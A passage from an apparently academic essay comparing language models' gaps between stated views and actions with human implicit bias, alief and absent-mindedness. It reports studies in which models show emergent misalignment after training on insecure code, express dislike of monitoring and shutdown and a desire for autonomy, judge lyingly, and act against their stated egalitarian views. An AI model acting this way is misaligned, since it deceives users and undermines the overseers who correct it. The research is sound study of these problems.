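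Answers that followed the same passage were more alike than answers that followed different passages about the same case. A standard measure of this is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between the averages for different passages and W is the variance among answers that follow the same passage. If the reasoning made no difference, the ICC would be 0. If it fixed the answer completely, the ICC would be 1. The values were typically around 0.5, so the shared reasoning explained about half the variation in the probabilities that a model gave for the same case.

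Suppose a model is equally likely to write either of two passages about a player before estimating the chance that the player is the werewolf. Its estimates average 30 percent after one passage and 50 percent after the other, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each average. The variance between passages (B) and the variance within them (W) are then both 100, so the ICC is 0.5. If an experimenter tells the model to vote against anyone who is more than 40 percent likely to be the werewolf, one instance may state 30 percent while another, which wrote the other passage, votes against the player. The experimenter would record a mismatch even though each instance may be acting on its own estimate.

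Such mismatches should occur in both directions, so they would largely cancel out over many runs. They can't explain why a model's decisions keep departing from its statements in the same direction, as when it gives one group lower marks. The 0.5 also applies only to variation within a case. If a model's answers about one patient vary by a few points while its answers about different patients vary by fifty, its instances mostly agree. Smolin and Wilder found that one instance's statements usually still helped to predict another's decisions.

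### Two outputs, one divided subject

On all of these views except Birch's, a statement and an action that conflicts with it belong to a single subject if both come from one model, in one conversation and one persona. This is the safest standard for calling a model divided in the way Juliet is. We should also require that the statement is still in the model's context when it acts and that the conflict recurs in many conversations, since a single lapse would prove little about Juliet either.

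Gemma2 27B meets the first part of this standard because it worked out which button its instructions favored, then pressed a different one in the same response. The judges that wrote "NON-COMPLIANT" in their reasoning and then gave the other label also meet it, although lying explains their behavior better. But most of the experiments on betting, diagnosis, values and stereotypes collected the statement and the decision in separate conversations. Of the views in the table, only the model-persona view implies that a mismatch between the two is a conflict within one subject.

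The best reply is that a disposition concerns what someone *would* do, and separate runs are a way of finding that out. An experimenter can let a model state its view, copy the conversation, then ask about the view again in one copy and have the model grade an essay in another. Both copies start with the same weights and the same text, so each shows what the other would have done if continued the same way. This is better evidence than we can get about a person, because once Juliet has graded an essay, nobody can have her grade it again as if for the first time.

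If a conversation is copied and the two copies end in conflicting outputs, the conflict supports a claim about a single divided subject, even though two instances produce the final outputs. When the conflicting outputs come from unrelated conversations, they support only a claim about the model. That may be all an employer needs to know before using the model on job applications, but it leaves open whether there is any single subject who is divided as Juliet is.

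### What if models feel nothing?

Fear is part of what keeps Gendler's visitor away from the middle of the glass walkway, and Schwitzgebel's account also includes conscious experience in belief. He thinks a missing experience is harder to excuse than missing behavior. A man who believes there is beer in his fridge may have many reasons not to mention it, but it is hard to imagine that he fully believes it is there and isn't surprised to find the shelf empty. If models have no experiences, they lack a part of belief whose absence is hard to excuse.

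According to *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026), psychologists often describe mental states without assuming that they are conscious. They speak of unconscious attitudes and biases, and study insects without deciding whether insects experience anything. They also credit scrub jays with "episodic-like" memory, a term that leaves open whether the birds consciously relive the past. A researcher could similarly speak of alief-like states if a model avoided something in response to a cue and kept avoiding it after accepting an argument that it was harmless. However, a person with an unconscious bias is still conscious, so this practice doesn't show that a system without any experience could have the same kind of state.

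A lack of feeling would also affect all of a model's beliefs equally. A model that can't be surprised by a black student's excellent essay can't be surprised to hear that Paris is in Germany either. Schwitzgebel would call it at best an in-between believer in both cases. Its lack of feeling therefore wouldn't explain why it acts consistently on what it states about Paris but not on what it states about equality. Schwitzgebel also grants that we often care a good deal more about behavior than about inner life.

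The objection about feelings matters more for some of the human patterns than for others. Ben feels nothing in particular as he drives toward the bridge, so a model could resemble him without feeling anything. Juliet has feelings about her students, but the marks she gives would be unfair even without them. The visitor's fear, however, seems to explain her hesitation. If we say that a model has an alief without fear, we need another explanation for why it holds back.

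Models may have something that plays part of the role that fear plays in an alief. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Oscar Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how much the current persona prefers a task. For the assistant persona, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, which tricks people into giving up their passwords. For a malicious persona, the signal was strong for phishing. So a model can represent something as better or worse in a way that depends on its persona, though this isn't evidence of feeling. A researcher could give a model the descriptions "safe to eat" and "not poisonous" and check whether the signal is weaker for the second, even when the model answers that both mean the same thing.

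Asking a model whether it feels afraid wouldn't settle whether it does, because a model's claims about its experience depend heavily on which persona the model has adopted. In the experiment with Aura, Beckmann and Butlin also asked 12 questions on topics such as conscious experience and AI safety, and another model scored each answer from 0 (like the assistant) to 9 (like Aura). Altering the stored vectors reduced the average score from 5.5 to 2.1.

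### Everything comes out as text

The visitor can say that the glass is safe while her hands shake. We take the shaking seriously because she can't easily stop it, whereas she chooses her words. A language model produces both its statements and its actions as tokens. An agent deletes a file by writing a command, much as it would write a sentence. Schwitzgebel notes that on some behaviorist accounts, belief requires dispositions to bodily action, so a robot might have beliefs but a purely text-based model never could.

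Reaction time, which the Implicit Association Test measures in people, has no close counterpart in models either. A standard model passes each token through the same sequence of layers, whether or not the word fits its usual associations, so it can't slow down before one name and not another. A reasoning model may write more text before a difficult answer, but developers can train it to write that text differently.

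But most of Juliet's bias doesn't depend on her body. She could teach an online course, communicate only by email, and still give her black students lower marks. Her marks and her opinions about equality would all reach the students as text, and they would still conflict. Slips can also occur in words, as the card player's did at the copying machine. So the lack of a body does little to weaken the comparison with implicit bias or absent-mindedness. It weakens the comparison with alief more, because the best examples of alief are people who tremble, recoil or gag.

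Researchers can also examine more than the text a model writes. The probabilities that Hofmann and colleagues measured could reveal a preference that might not have appeared in the model's text. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" was present before the model wrote any of the line. But that plan helps produce the line, whereas the visitor's trembling doesn't help her say that the glass is safe. A closer match to the trembling would be an internal reaction that opposes what the model is writing but doesn't stop it.

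As a rough rule, we learn most about people from the responses they control least. We can't apply this rule to models, because a developer can reward fair grading as easily as fair-sounding statements. An experimenter who wants to know which output training shaped less has to find out what the developer rewarded.

### Who taught the model what to say?

Juliet formed her opinion by reading the research, though she may also know what her colleagues would think of her if she disagreed. A model's developers, however, reward some of its answers directly. Beckmann and Butlin describe the persona selection model, a theory that a network first learns to imitate many characters and post-training then makes it favor the helpful assistant. If developers mainly correct what the assistant says about stereotypes, its statements could improve while its other judgments stay the same. The dialect study found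 this pattern when it compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5.

Post-training differs from the social pressure that can make people say things they don't believe. Schwitzgebel treats yielding to outside pressure as an excuse because its effects are limited. If a gunman forbids a man to mention his beer, he still thinks of it as in the fridge and will talk about it freely once the gunman has gone. The pressure on a model ended before the conversation began, but it left a lasting disposition in the weights. A better human comparison is a child whose parents praised her for saying fair things until she said them without thinking. She isn't speaking under duress, but we would still have to watch her with other children to learn whether she had become fair.

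Training a model on one kind of output can also change its other outputs. When researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure code, it also began to express hostility toward humans and give malicious advice on unrelated subjects, while copies trained on secure code did not. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it seems to occur because training can shift the model's whole persona more easily than it can change only how the model writes code.

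Training a model to make certain claims about itself can affect more than those claims, in the same way. James Chua and colleagues trained a model on just 600 short questions and answers in which it claimed to be conscious. The model then also expressed dislike of monitoring and shutdown, and a desire for autonomy, which the examples hadn't taught it. This counts against the idea that post-training can only teach a model to repeat approved sentences. The effects that Beckmann and Butlin list are attitudes, not actions, so they don't show that such training changes what the model does. But post-training appears to affect decisions too, as in the 2026 research on hiring.

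How deep a trained avowal goes may depend on whether the model is playing a role or has taken on a persona. Congdon objects that if one instruction to act as a villain can reverse a model's apparent beliefs, those beliefs are closer to predictions about a text than to psychological states. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments that help to answer him. An assistant that was only playing the villain Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. Role-play as historical figures also left a model's internal representation of what is true largely intact, but emergent misalignment changed it more broadly. A model, like an actor, can therefore reverse what it says without reversing how it is disposed to act.

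Researchers could train two copies of the same model differently to see how its words and conduct develop, which they can't do with a person like Juliet. They would start with a model that hasn't been through post-training, reward one copy only for egalitarian statements and the other only for fair grading, then test each on what it hadn't been taught. If the first copy talked about equality but graded no more fairly than before, the training would have reproduced Juliet's pattern. If the second began to defend equality in discussion, learning to grade fairly would have changed what it says.

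### Remedies that don't match up

Ben needs a reminder, the visitor on the walkway needs practice, and Juliet can correct herself for a while by reflecting. Models have apparent equivalents of these remedies, but reminders, arguments and reflection all reach a model as more text in its context. A sentence that restates a neglected fact may also suggest what the user wants. A chain of thought may help the model apply a principle, or it may just give it room to do a calculation. This may be why reasoning both lowered Claude's bias in word pairing and narrowed the gap between belief and action in the maze, whereas in people we would expect reflection to help Ben much more than Juliet. So if a remedy works on a model, we can't infer which human pattern the model had until we have compared the remedy with similar text that lacks the part thought to make it work.

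Further training can change a model more broadly than practice changes a person. Someone who drives a detour for a month learns a new route and otherwise stays much the same, but training a model on one narrow task may change its character, as happened with the model trained on insecure code. An experimenter who tried to correct a model's bias by training it on thousands of fair grading decisions would therefore have to check what else had changed.

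Repetition can also change a model's behavior without any training. Beckmann and Butlin cite studies in which conversations full of risky financial advice, or of facts about Hitler, pushed models toward broadly malicious behavior. Like a human habit, this behavior was difficult to reverse once established, but unlike a human habit, it doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

Researchers can also intervene directly in a model. Christina Lu and colleagues stopped Aura-like behavior by keeping the model's internal activity from moving too far from that of the assistant persona. The same technique could help show where a bias comes from. If a model grades unfairly late in a long conversation, and holding it in the assistant persona makes it fair again, the unfairness came with a change of character. If the bias remains, it belongs to the assistant that states the egalitarian view, which strengthens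 the case for comparing the model with Juliet.

### Which features carry over to models?

The table compares the three human patterns with what researchers have found in models. "Supported" means at least one experiment described here fits that part of the human pattern, "contradicted" means the evidence goes against it, and "untested" means none of these experiments settles it.

| Feature of the human pattern | Implicit bias | Alief | Absent-mindedness |
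|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject:** one individual states a view and acts against it | Untested | Untested | Supported in Gemma2 27B |
| **Feeling:** the reaction includes whatever feeling the pattern requires | Untested | Untested | Supported, since a slip requires none |
| **Channel:** the conflict appears where it would in a person | Supported for written judgments | Contradicted for bodily reactions | Supported for slips in words |
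| **Origin:** the reaction comes from association or habit, apart from the avowal | Supported in GPT-3.5; contradicted in later hiring tests | Untested | Supported by the altered riddles |
| **Remedy:** what helps a person also helps the model, and what fails also fails | Contradicted in Claude Opus 4.1; supported in Gemini 2.5 Flash | Untested | Untested |

Each "supported" mark applies only to that feature, not to the whole pattern. Gemma2 27B, for example, was marked "supported" though it may not have forgotten anything. Nobody checked whether an applicant's background influenced the loan decisions in which Grok 4.1 Fast called it irrelevant. Such a check might have changed the mark in the first cell for implicit bias.

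The two marks for the remedy of implicit bias depend on whether the models' bias survived reasoning, as Juliet's bias survives reflection. Both marks come from word-pairing tests, so they would carry little weight compared with a test in which the models graded essays.

Alief has the fewest marks of any kind because researchers have hardly looked for it in models. Its one "contradicted" mark is the least certain, because it is based on models not having a body. There would be reason to change that mark if researchers found an internal signal that conflicted with the model's words and weakened with repetition but not with argument.
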